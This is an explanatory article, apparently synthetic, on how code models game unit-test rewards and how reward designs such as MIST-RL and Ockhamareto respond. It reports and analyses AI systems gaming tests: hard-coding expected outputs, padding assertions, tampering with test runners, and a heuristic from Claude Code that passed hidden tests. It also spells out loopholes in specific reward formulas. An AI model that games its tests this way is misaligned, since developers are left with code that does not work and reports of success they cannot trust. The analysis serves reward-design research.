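# How code models game unit-test rewards, and how reward design responds

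## How test-based rewards work and what counts as gaming them

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it widely for programming because a computer can run code and check its output without a human reader.

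The check covers only part of what the developer wants, though, so a model can learn to write code that passes the check without doing the job. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning reward from the grader without accomplishing the intended task. The grader is the tests together with the program that runs them and turns the outcome into a reward. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that turns a task into an output, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task by that policy.

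### From tests to a reward

A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. In Python the check usually takes the form of an assertion, a statement that some condition holds; if it does not hold, the program stops with an error. Suppose the task is a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Every fourth year is one, except for century years that 400 does not divide. Here is a correct solution with three tests (`year % 4` is the remainder after division by 4):

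```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def test_ordinary_year():
    assert is_leap(2023) == False

def test_fourth_year():
    assert is_leap(2024) == True

def test_century():
    assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

Two ways of turning test results into a reward are common. For a program C and a set of tests T:

```
all-or-nothing:  R(C) = 1 if C passes every test in T, otherwise 0
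share passed:    R(C) = (tests in T that C passes) / (all tests in T)
```

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the all-or-nothing reward as standard and defines it over "an assumed ideal test suite", an assumption that leads to most of the problems with this reward.

Rewarding the share of tests passed gives a weak model something to learn from before it can solve a whole problem, but it also rewards code that does very little. A function that checks only `year % 4 == 0` passes two of the three tests above and scores 0.67, as does a function whose whole body is `return False`. *RefineRL* (2026), a method for competitive programming, compares an all-or-nothing reward with two partial rewards that count only the tests a program passes before its first failure. One partial reward is the share of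 tests counted this way, and the other squares that share so that early, easy tests add less to the reward.

*Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment with a poorly designed partial reward. A small model, Qwen 3 4B, received 0.2 for a program that ran without error but printed a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. During training, the reward from partial credit rose clearly faster than the reward from full solutions. The model often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0".

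### How GRPO spreads a rare trick

The reward alone does not change a model. Many coding projects use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. For each task the policy produces a group of rollouts, and GRPO scores each one against the others:

```
advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
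```

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that rollout, a negative one lowers it, and a clipping rule limits how much those probabilities can change in a single update.

Suppose a task is too hard for the current policy, and of eight rollouts, seven are honest attempts that fail and one passes by a trick. With an all-or-nothing reward, the mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.33. The trick's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = +2.65, and each failure's is (0 − 0.125)/0.33 = −0.38. The update therefore reinforces the trick seven times as strongly as it discourages each honest attempt.

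*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if a fraction p of rollouts passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1−p)). A pass therefore has a larger advantage when passes are rarer. A single pass in a group of 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, would have an advantage of +7.9. As the trick spreads, its advantage falls to +1.73 when two rollouts in eight use it and +1 when four do, but it stays positive until every rollout passes and the model has no differences in reward to learn from.

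Training can reinforce a trick only after the model happens to produce it. If the trick appears in one attempt out of a hundred, a group of eight attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has about a 47 per cent chance. Training runs go through thousands of tasks, so a trick that works on many of them has many chances to appear. In Mroueh's analysis, a success probability that starts at zero stays at zero, so the model would not learn a trick that it never produces at the start.

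The same arithmetic can give a small partial reward as much weight as a full one. A reward of 0.2 among seven zeros has an advantage of +2.65, the same as a reward of 1 would have, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. It measures that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs of the current policy, of the logarithm of (probability under the current policy / probability under the reference model). GRPO multiplies this quantity by a coefficient β and subtracts it from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. Older methods subtracted the penalty from the reward, while GRPO applies it separately in the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

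What the penalty does to a trick follows from a formula of Mroueh's. If one ignores clipping and solves each training step exactly, the new policy is the starting policy with its probabilities reweighted:

```
new probability of an output ∝ starting probability × exp(w / β)
```

The weight w is the advantage, so it depends only on whether the output passes. Under this formula, training raises the pass rate but keeps the ratio of tricks to honest solutions the same as in the starting model. Tricks therefore stay a small share of passes on easy tasks, where honest solutions are plentiful. When the model can hardly ever solve a task honestly, nearly all of its passes are tricks, and training makes those tricks more common.

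The coefficient β sets how far the amplification goes. For a task with a starting pass rate of 1 in 8, Mroueh's recursion settles at about 16 per cent for β = 10, about 51 per cent for β = 1, and almost 100 per cent for β = 0.1. Real training falls short of this. In his experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with β = 0.1, the average success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. The formula treats a hack and a real solution the same way, so a penalty strong enough to limit hacking also limits honest learning. That is one reason some recent projects, such as *AgentMath* (2025), omit the KL term to encourage exploration.

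There is still a decent theoretical case for keeping the trained model close to the starting model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that optimising an imperfect reward minus a suitable penalty for distance from the starting policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. The better the two rewards correlate under the starting policy, the smaller the penalty can be. However, their theory favours measuring distance by the χ² divergence between the situations and actions that the two policies visit, rather than the KL divergence between their choices of action. In their experiments, the χ² version was less sensitive to the choice of penalty coefficient and often reached a higher true reward.

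### What counts as reward hacking

Four programs for the leap-year task show the outcomes that a grader has to deal with.

| Body of the function | The three tests | On all years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| the full rule | pass | correct | intended solution |
| `return year % 4 == 0` | fails on 1900 | wrong for some centuries | honest failure |
| `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | pass | wrong for 2000 | wrong code, thin tests |
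| `return year == 2024` | pass | wrong for every other leap year | reward hacking |

An all-or-nothing reward gives three of these programs the same score. The program that omits the 400-year rule and the one that hard-codes 2024 are both wrong, and both earn 1. But a person who had never seen the tests might forget the 400-year rule, whereas `year == 2024` makes sense only if the writer knows that a test checks 2024. So code counts as gaming the reward when the proxy reward (the one the grader gives) is high, the true reward (how well the code does the intended job) is low, and the way the code earns the reward depends on the grader.

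The contrast between proxy and true reward comes from formal work. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In its example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy also rewards a clean bedroom, raising it can never lower the true reward.

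That example allows only policies that definitely clean a room or definitely leave it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may also act at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. By this standard, practically every finite test suite is hackable. However, the result establishes only that hacking is possible, not whether training will lead to it.

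Laidlaw and colleagues instead define hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. This fits test rewards well, because passing tests correlates with correctness in code that an ordinary model writes, and optimisation weakens that correlation. But the definition applies to a whole policy, so a model that learns to cheat on one task in twenty while solving more of the other nineteen than before would not count as hacking, since its true reward has gone up. Judging each rollout separately is more useful for finding faults in a reward.

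The most common hard case in judging single rollouts is code written in good faith to fit the visible tests. Programmers read tests to find out what a vague specification means, and a model that does the same is behaving normally. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count opening the test files as hacking, but does count adding special cases to the solution for the expected outputs found there. It puts a doubtful rule of thumb in a separate category, "heuristic", if nothing suggests it was built around the tests. This seems the right place to draw the line, though a judge who sees only the finished code must infer from it how the solution was built.

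Checks that cover too little or test the wrong thing also cause disputes about what counts as gaming. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven tests it was asked for, but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one. The agent passed when it should not have, and the paper classifies the case as a task or verifier fault rather than hacking.

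Some attempts to game the tests have no effect on the reward. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent that repairs software repositories, separates hacks that were present from hacks that were effective. An agent may try to cheat by weakening a graded test file, but the grader overwrites the file before running the tests, so the reward cannot change. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, likewise found hacking in submissions that failed even the visible tests. Such attempts matter for judging a model's conduct, but effective hacks matter more for reward design because they are the only ones that training can reward and reinforce.

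What counts as gaming can also depend on the instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses several versions of a prompt, one of which tells the model that its only goal is to make the grading script pass. Under that prompt, `return year == 2024` does what the user asked for, but it would not if the prompt asked for a leap-year function.

Some writers distinguish gaming, where the agent exploits the grader as it stands (for example, by naming 2024 in the function), from tampering, where the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward (for example, by replacing the function that runs the tests). Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the boundary imprecise. Both pose the same problem for a reward designer.

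### Hidden tests and mutants

The standard way to detect hacks is to run hidden tests, which are not shown to the policy, to check whether a solution works in general. In the leap-year task, a hidden test on 2028 would catch the program that hard-codes 2024. A test on 2000 would catch both that program and the one that omits the 400-year rule.

Pass rates on visible and hidden tests can differ widely. *hacktrace* (2026) lists ten training runs in one setting, seven of which ended in hacking. Those seven had pass rates between 0.90 and 1.00 on the visible tests and 0.017 on the full set. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the same table, a run with a gap of 0.25 is labeled honest and one with a gap of 0.33 is labeled hacking.

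Hidden tests, like all tests, check only the inputs someone chose. In *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's agent Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests three times with a heuristic that was not a general solution, because the test cases were poorly distributed. No other hack found in the benchmark passed all the hidden tests for an unambiguous problem. Hidden tests therefore catch most hacks of this type, but they are weak evidence of intent, because a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may be a hack or just a mistake.

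How good is a set of tests, then? One way to measure it is to break the program on purpose. A mutant is a copy of a correct program with one small fault put in, and the mutation score of a test suite is the share of mutants that it detects:

```
mutation score = (mutants that fail at least one test) / (all mutants)
```

The three tests catch three of four mutants of the correct `is_leap`, giving a mutation score of 3/4. The test on 2024 catches the mutant that divides by 5 instead of 4 and the one that changes `year % 100 != 0` to `year % 100 == 0`. The third mutant changes the first `and` to `or` and fails because it treats 2023 as a leap year. The fourth drops the clause about 400 and passes all three tests. Adding an assertion about 2000 raises the score to 4/4. Adding one about 2028 instead leaves it at 3/4, even though that assertion would catch the program that hard-codes 2024. Mutation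 score measures how well tests detect small errors in a correct program, not whether they detect hard-coding.

The mutation score matters most when the model's job is to write the tests. Xu and colleagues say a test should be sound, meaning that the correct solution passes it, and discriminative, meaning that wrong solutions fail it. They warn that rewarding soundness alone produces trivial tests. An example is the permissive test `assert is_leap(2024) in (True, False)`, which wrong programs pass as easily as right ones. Writing hundreds of these, or repeating one good assertion many times, does not raise the mutation score.

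### Reward shaping and its limits

When a reward turns out to be hackable, the natural response is to add something to it, such as a bonus for useful behaviour, a cap, or a deduction for length. This is called reward shaping. People used it, and found that it can backfire, long before language models existed. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which a learning program rode a simulated bicycle. The program earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away, and it ended up circling near the start. In the slides' simplified version, each step has a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn +2 − 1 = +1, and the rider can repeat the pair for ever.

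Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the additions that are free of this danger. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay for each move from s to s′ the change in potential:

```
F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Adding such a term doesn't change which policies are optimal.

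To prove this, let Q(s, a) be the best total reward one can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the same equation for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), with reward R + F in place of R. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. In the bicycle example, a step forward gains 3 in potential and the step back loses 3, so circling no longer earns a net reward.

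Something similar works for an agent that edits code over many steps. Let the potential be the share of tests that currently pass, and set it to zero when the episode ends. An edit that fixes a test brings a bonus, breaking the test again brings an equal penalty, and at the end the agent loses whatever bonus it has accumulated. Over a whole rollout, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(starting state), regardless of what the agent did. The bonuses can therefore guide learning, but they cannot change which rollout has the highest return. In the simplest form of GRPO, with one total reward per rollout, they have no effect, because every rollout of a task receives the same constant and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

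Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other kind of change can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. (Later work, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), describes the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.)

Under an all-or-nothing reward, a hack that always passes the tests earns 1 every time. No policy can earn more, so the hack is optimal, and it beats honest attempts if they sometimes fail. By the theorem, adding a potential-based term leaves the hack optimal. A term meant to remove the hack has to change the optimum, so it must be of the unsafe kind. The designer must base it on something a program can measure, such as length, the number of assertions or the size of an edit, and good solutions may share that feature with the hack.

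A deduction for comparing `year` with a four-digit number would remove `return year == 2024`. It would also penalise a correct function for historical dates that starts with `if year < 1582`, because the older calendar had no leap-year exception for centuries. Keeping the deduction small does not help much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards favours tasks on which the rollouts differ little. If eight correct programs pass every test, and the one that handles the old calendar loses 0.01 of its reward, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven each get +0.38.

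## Repeated assertions in a test-writing model

Some projects use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes tests instead of solutions. Developers can use its tests to choose among candidate programs, so a test suite is useful only if wrong programs fail it. The easiest way to game the reward is assertion padding, which means adding assertions that raise the reward but check nothing new. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method with several reward terms meant to discourage padding and redundant tests.

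### Why counting assertions or covered lines invites padding

Suppose the policy has to test a function that squares a number:

```python
def f(x):
    return x * x
```

A reward of one point per passing assertion gives ten points to a suite that repeats `assert f(2) == 4` ten times. A suite that checks `f(2) == 4` and `f(3) == 9` gets two points, although only the second suite would catch a mutant that computes `x + x`, since 2 + 2 is also 4. Rewarding the share of assertions that pass has a similar weakness. A suite with one correct assertion and one wrong one scores 0.5, and adding eight copies of the correct one raises the score to 0.9.

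Another common reward is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Ten copies of an assertion earn no more coverage than one. But `assert f(3) is not None` earns the full reward, because it runs the function's only line, even though it accepts almost any answer. *Ockhamareto* (2026), another method for training test writers, gives coverage no weight for this reason. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), model-written tests for one Java problem covered every line and branch but had a mutation score of 4 per cent. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) gives a less crude example of a weak assertion, checking only that a number is positive or nonzero, which still accepts many wrong values.

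More tests do not reliably help either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only weak correlations between the number of tests in a model-written suite and its mutation score. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), one configuration change cut an average of 33.4 assertions from the suites written by Anthropic's Opus model but lowered the mutation score by only 1.16 points.

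### Two earlier reward designs

*PyTester* (Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 770 million parameters trained to write assertions from the description of a programming problem. The paper compares seven rewards based on valid syntax, passing against a reference solution, and line coverage. Coverage earned a reward only if every assertion passed.

| Reward | Line coverage | Mutation score |
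|---|---|---|
| syntax only | 79.47% | 60.96% |
| coverage only | 81.96% | 56.47% |
| syntax and coverage | 80.98% | 61.45% |

Of the seven rewards, the coverage-only reward produced the highest coverage, but the resulting tests caught fewer mutants than those of a model rewarded only for syntax. One possible explanation is that the model learned to reach lines without checking their results.

Requiring every assertion to pass also discourages a model from adding new checks, but not from copying existing ones. Suppose a model gets each new assertion right 90 per cent of the time. Ten different assertions then all pass about 35 per cent of the time, whereas ten copies of one assertion all pass 90 per cent of the time. PyTester's reward gave no extra credit for copies, but training could still reinforce the habit, because the fine-tuned model often repeated assertions before any reinforcement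 learning.

Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, trained OpenAI's Codex to write tests in C#. Their method, RLSQM, scores a test from its text, without running it. A test with invalid syntax scores −1, and a valid test scores 1 if it has a chosen property and 0 if it does not. One such property is containing an assertion, so a test with several assertions scores no higher than a test with one. A second model learns to predict these scores, and its predictions serve as the reward.

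When Steenhoek and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Codex, training became unstable and the model produced repeated assertions or comments, or empty tests. The repetition was probably not reward hacking, since the reward was designed to give no credit for duplicates and the original model already tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit. Starting from a model fine-tuned on tests filtered for quality reduced the problem.

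RLSQM also checked tests for duplicate assertions. An empty test has none and would score 1. The check covers only identical assertions that directly follow one another, so a test could alternate between two assertions and pass. Rewarding the absence of duplicates did not reliably reduce them. They appeared in 2.26 per cent of the original model's tests, and in 2.78 per cent after training first to avoid duplicates and then to include assertions. The lowest rate, 0.55 per cent, came from a model rewarded for calling the method under test and avoiding conditional logic.

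### The MIST-RL reward, term by term

Both earlier designs reward properties that a useless test can have. MIST-RL instead rewards detecting mutants. Its policy starts from CodeRM-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that specialises in writing unit tests. For each function, a program creates mutants by changing operators, comparisons and constants, and GRPO compares eight suites at a time, without a KL penalty. The reward goes through the tests in a suite in order. With the coefficients that Zhu and colleagues list, test number t earns:

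```
fails on the correct program:    r = −1
passes, detects no new mutant:   r = −0.5 × exp(t / 10)
passes, detects new mutants:     r = 0.05 × quality + 3 × (total weight of new mutants)

suite reward = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / √K
```

K is the number of tests. A failed test also ends the scoring of the suite, and a suite with invalid syntax or no tests scores −100.

A test earns credit only for mutants that no earlier test detected. A second copy of `f(2) == 4` detects nothing new, so it earns none. Detecting a mutant in more complex code earns more credit.

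The redundancy penalty for a test that passes but detects nothing new is 0.55 in first position, 1.36 in tenth and 3.69 in twentieth, so it works as a stopping rule. If a useful test would detect one mutant of weight 1, and ignoring the quality bonus and the division by √K, attempting a second test raises the expected reward when its chance of success exceeds 17 per cent. The threshold rises to 31 per cent for the tenth test and 55 per cent for the twentieth.

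The formula gives the model little reason to put its most productive tests first, although Zhu and colleagues say the growing penalty makes it do so. A useful test earns the same reward in any position, and a redundant test incurs a smaller penalty when it comes early. Only the rule that scoring ends when a test fails favours putting useful tests first.

The quality bonus is a heuristic score that favours specific and varied assertions, such as strict equality checks, over generic true-or-false ones. A model could raise this score by piling assertions into one test, so Zhu and colleagues add "a saturation bound to prevent reward hacking via assertion stacking". They do not give the scale of the score or the level of the bound.

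**Division by √K.** This reduces the advantage that a long suite would get from adding up many rewards.

The leap-year function and its four mutants from the previous section show how the terms combine. A lean suite checks 2024, 1900 and 2000, and detects all four mutants. A padded suite makes the same three checks, then repeats the 2024 check seven more times. The coefficients come from Zhu and colleagues. The mutant weights and quality scores are invented, and all are set to 1.

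| | Lean suite (3 tests) | Padded suite (10 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, two new mutants | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| 1900, one new mutant | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 2000, one new mutant | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| seven copies of the 2024 test | none | −7.19 |
| Sum | 12.15 | 4.96 |
| Sum divided by √K | 7.01 | 1.57 |

If the redundancy penalty were removed, the padded suite would score 3.84, still well below the lean one. Removing the restriction to new mutants has a much larger effect. Ten copies of the 2024 test would then earn 6.05 each, for a suite reward of 19.13, while the lean suite would score 8.75. Dividing by √K cannot prevent this because the sum grows faster than √K, so the model would do best by repeating a test that detects only half of the mutants.

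### Room that the reward still leaves

Could a model earn more by spreading the same detections over more tests, each of which collects the quality bonus? Let a be the bonus per test and b the total value of the detected mutants. If K tests each detect something new, the suite reward is:

```
(aK + b) / √K = a√K + b/√K
```

The first part grows with K and the second shrinks. The derivative with respect to K is zero at K = b/a, so extra tests raise the reward once aK exceeds b. But every test needs a new mutant to receive the bonus, and if mutants weigh at least 1, each is worth at least 3. So b is at least 3K, and aK can exceed it only if a is greater than 3. Since the quality score has a coefficient of 0.05, the score would have to be above 60. On a scale from 0 to 10, for instance, splitting tests to collect bonuses would never raise the reward.

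The reward in the pseudocode in *MIST-RL*'s appendix differs from the main formula. It uses a coefficient of 1 for detected mutants instead of 3, deducts 10 for a failed test instead of 1, and doesn't divide by √K. The total is then aK + b, which rises with every split. In the leap-year example, tests on 2023, 1900, 2024 and 2000, in that order, each detect one new mutant. This four-test suite scores 4.36 under the appendix's reward and the lean suite scores 4.31, while under the main formula they score 6.10 and 7.01. Because GRPO's updates don't depend on the scale of rewards, even a difference of 0.05 can determine which suites training reinforces if all eight suites detect the same mutants.

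The appendix also mentions a shortcut that limits the calculation to mutants that a simple preliminary test can detect. Taken literally, this would exclude the hard mutants that the method is supposed to reward.

Dividing by √K can also penalize useful tests. Suppose a first test detects 20 mutants and a second detects one more. The reward is 60.05 for the first test alone but 63.10/√2 = 44.62 for both, so the model loses reward by detecting the additional mutant. Early tests often detect most of the mutants. When Zhu and colleagues had CodeRM-8B write 20 tests per problem, about the first five accounted for over 85 per cent of the full suite's mutation score.

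The largest gap is that the reward scores test methods, and a method can contain many assertions. If a model puts the checks on 2024, 1900 and 2000 into a single method, K is 1 and the reward is 12.05, compared with 7.01 for three separate methods. Adding seven more copies of an assertion to that method incurs no penalty. The saturation bound limits how much the copies can add to the quality score, but it does not remove the incentive to add them below the bound. Combining different checks is risky because one wrong assertion makes the whole method fail, but copies of a correct assertion add no such risk. MIST-RL's penalties therefore discourage redundant tests much more than redundant assertions.

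### What training produced

Zhu and colleagues compared the trained model with CodeRM-8B and with the larger general-purpose model Qwen3-14B on three programming benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Tests per suite | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeRM-8B | 7.61 | 45.53% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 58.69% |
| | MIST-RL | 6.14 | 74.03% |
| MBPP+ | CodeRM-8B | 6.55 | 61.08% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 4.35 | 66.50% |
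| | MIST-RL | 5.17 | 70.27% |
| DS-1000 | CodeRM-8B | 7.37 | 49.08% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 4.95 | 53.20% |
| | MIST-RL | 5.78 | 57.90% |

MIST-RL detected the most mutants on all three benchmarks, with fewer tests than CodeRM-8B but more than Qwen3-14B. The gain was 28.5 percentage points on HumanEval+ and about 9 points on each of the other two.

MIST-RL's better tests were somewhat more useful for choosing programs. Using them to pick one of ten candidate solutions gave a correct program for 48.78 per cent of HumanEval+ problems, against 45.73 per cent with CodeRM-8B's tests. That is a difference of five problems out of 164, and it shrinks to two with 20 candidates.

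The function `move_one_ball` should tell whether rotating a list can sort it, and one mutant skips the rotation by one position. CodeRM-8B's test used `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`, which a different rotation sorts, so the mutant still gave the right answer. MIST-RL's test used `[2, 1]`, which only the skipped rotation can sort. This exposes the mutant if the function returns False when it finds no suitable rotation. However, the listing in the appendix ends with `return True`, so both versions would return True for every list and no test could tell them apart.

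Two further training runs on HumanEval+ each left out one part of the reward. Without the redundancy penalty, suites grew from 6.14 to 14.20 tests while the mutation score stayed high. The penalty clearly affects suite length, but this result is hard to reconcile with the main formula. In that formula, a test that detects nothing would lower the reward even without the penalty, because of the division by √K. Training may have used the appendix version, where such a test would not lower the reward once the penalty is removed.

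In the run that ignored which mutants earlier tests had already detected, the score fell to 65.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues say the policy collapsed into "simple, repetitive tests", as expected from the arithmetic for ten copies of the 2024 test. This score is still nearly 20 points above CodeRM-8B's, so most of the improvement on this benchmark did not depend on incremental credit.

The remark about repetitive tests is the closest the paper comes to reporting padding. Zhu and colleagues guard against assertion stacking but do not report observing it, and they do not test removing the saturation bound. Their evidence supports the measures against redundant tests, but they justify the bound only by argument.

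### Caps and saturation bounds

Experiments with chat models support bounding rewards. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on rewards from a learned model of human preferences. With an unbounded reward, the score kept rising while a separate judge increasingly preferred the answers from before training. A lower ceiling on the reward reduced this problem. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, which they get by applying an S-shaped function to the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score.

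A model trained with rewards clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean won almost none of its comparisons with the model it started from, whereas one trained with the S-shaped reward, which is also bounded, won about 71 per cent. A likely reason is that the running mean rises as the model finds ways to score higher, so the limit rises with it. A cap on assertions should therefore be a fixed number, not a multiple of the number the policy currently writes. This evidence applies only partly to MIST-RL, since Fu and colleagues tested only dialogue and found a smaller benefit under GRPO.

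The argument against a hard cap is that it "collapses distinctions among high-utility responses", as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. They used rewards to steer a chat model while it generated text, without retraining it. Capping the reward lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96 with one of their two steering methods and raised it slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29, with the other. A smooth threshold scored higher with both, at 3.37 and 3.40.

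Their theory also shows that erasing differences in reward is not always harmful. They prove that, with a fixed upper limit on reward and a KL penalty, the best reward function gives full reward above a threshold and none below it. The threshold must equal the average quality the resulting policy achieves. In practice they use a smooth version, because with a hard threshold a small change in an answer's score can switch its reward from nothing to the maximum.

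A smooth bound on a bonus for assertion count, though, has a weakness under GRPO. An invented bonus of n/(n + 3) for n assertions, for example, gives 0.50 for three assertions and 0.91 for 30. If eight suites detect the same mutants and otherwise earn the same reward, but one has 30 assertions and the rest have three, GRPO would strongly reinforce the suite with 30, however small the coefficient on the bonus. With a hard cap at three assertions, all eight would receive the same reward, so each would have an advantage of zero.

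The hard cap seems the better choice here, because the number of assertions adds little information about a suite's quality once the reward counts detected mutants. Capping the reward for detected mutants would be a mistake, since a suite that detects 40 faults is better than one that detects 20 and the policy should learn the difference.

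## Rewarding small suites and useful assertions

MIST-RL penalizes each redundant test. A good penalty is hard to set in advance because functions differ in how many tests they need. *Ockhamareto* sampled many suites for each of 100 Python functions and looked for the number of tests beyond which further tests detect few additional mutants. The median was three, but the number ranged from one to fourteen, and neither the length nor the complexity of a function predicted it.

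The method therefore compares the suites the policy writes for the same function, instead of penalizing each test, and gives a bonus to those that no other suite beats. It also credits each test for the mutants it detects. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit more finely, to individual assertions.

### A bonus for suites that no other suite beats

For each function, the policy writes eight complete suites, each in a single response. The quality q of a suite is:

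```
q = 0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the correct program) + 0.8 × (mutation score)
```

A suite that fails to run has quality 0. If n is the number of tests, suite j dominates suite i when:

```
q_j ≥ q_i  and  n_j ≤ n_i,  and at least one of the two is strict
```

The suites that no other suite dominates form the Pareto front. On the front, a suite with higher quality always has more tests. Each suite on it receives:

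```
bonus = 0.15 + 0.15 × rank
```

The rank lies between 0 and 1 and favours suites with fewer tests.

According to *Ockhamareto*, a suite that gives up quality to save tests is "by construction, dominated by its larger-but-better neighbor" and earns no bonus. This does not follow from the condition. A larger suite can never dominate a smaller one, because it fails the requirement n_j ≤ n_i. Three invented suites show the effect, with a rank of 1 for the smallest suite on the front and 0 for the largest:

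| Suite | Quality | Tests | Bonus | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 | 0.15 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.7 | 5 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

Only C is eliminated, because A is better and smaller. B detects far fewer mutants than A or C but still earns the largest bonus. The discussion of limitations in *Ockhamareto* is consistent with the condition but contradicts the claim. In its example, a suite with one more test and one more detected mutant neither dominates the original nor is dominated by it.

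The bonus halves B's disadvantage but does not remove it. This depends on the training algorithm computing the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean. Also dividing by the standard deviation would let a tiny bonus count as much as a large one. Two suites on the front can differ by at most 0.15 in bonus, so a tiny suite overtakes the largest one only if its quality is less than 0.15 lower. When all tests pass on the correct program, that corresponds to 0.15/0.8, or about 19 points of mutation score.

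The loophole is therefore easiest to exploit on hard functions. If the largest suite on the front detects 15 per cent of the mutants and all its tests pass, it earns 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.47. A suite containing only `assert True` earns 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.50, unless another one-test suite detects a mutant and dominates it.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small but Mighty*, found the same weakness when using a language model to search for good test suites without training the model. GEPA, one of the methods they compared with their own, included suite size among the objectives of its Pareto front, and near-empty suites stayed on the front because nothing smaller could beat them. Their own search puts no pressure on size until the best suite so far passes a quality threshold. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, it produced suites averaging 29.1 tests and a quality (coverage times mutation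 score) of 0.976, compared with 67.2 tests and 0.895 for GEPA. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the threshold.

A training reward could use a similar threshold, for example by giving the bonus only to suites within 0.1 of the group's best quality. That would exclude suite B, but the designer would then have to decide how much quality a smaller suite may give up, which the Pareto condition was meant to avoid.

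A second loophole carries over from MIST-RL, because n counts test functions, not assertions. If a policy merges suite A's four tests into one function that detects the same mutants, the new suite has quality 0.8 with a single test and dominates A, B and C. The results below count test functions, so they cannot show whether the policy merged tests this way.

### Credit for the test that detects a mutant first

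GRPO ordinarily gives every token of a suite the same advantage, so the useless tests in a good suite gain probability along with the useful ones. *Ockhamareto* adds an offset to the tokens of each test. As in MIST-RL, only the first test to detect a mutant gets credit for it. A passing test scores the share of all mutants credited to it, and a failing test incurs a penalty. The method then subtracts the mean score of the suite's tests and multiplies the result by 0.5. In the paper's worked example, three tests are the first to detect 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants:

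| Test | New mutants | Score | Score minus mean (0.14) | Offset per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 40 | 0.40 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| second | 2 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| third | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

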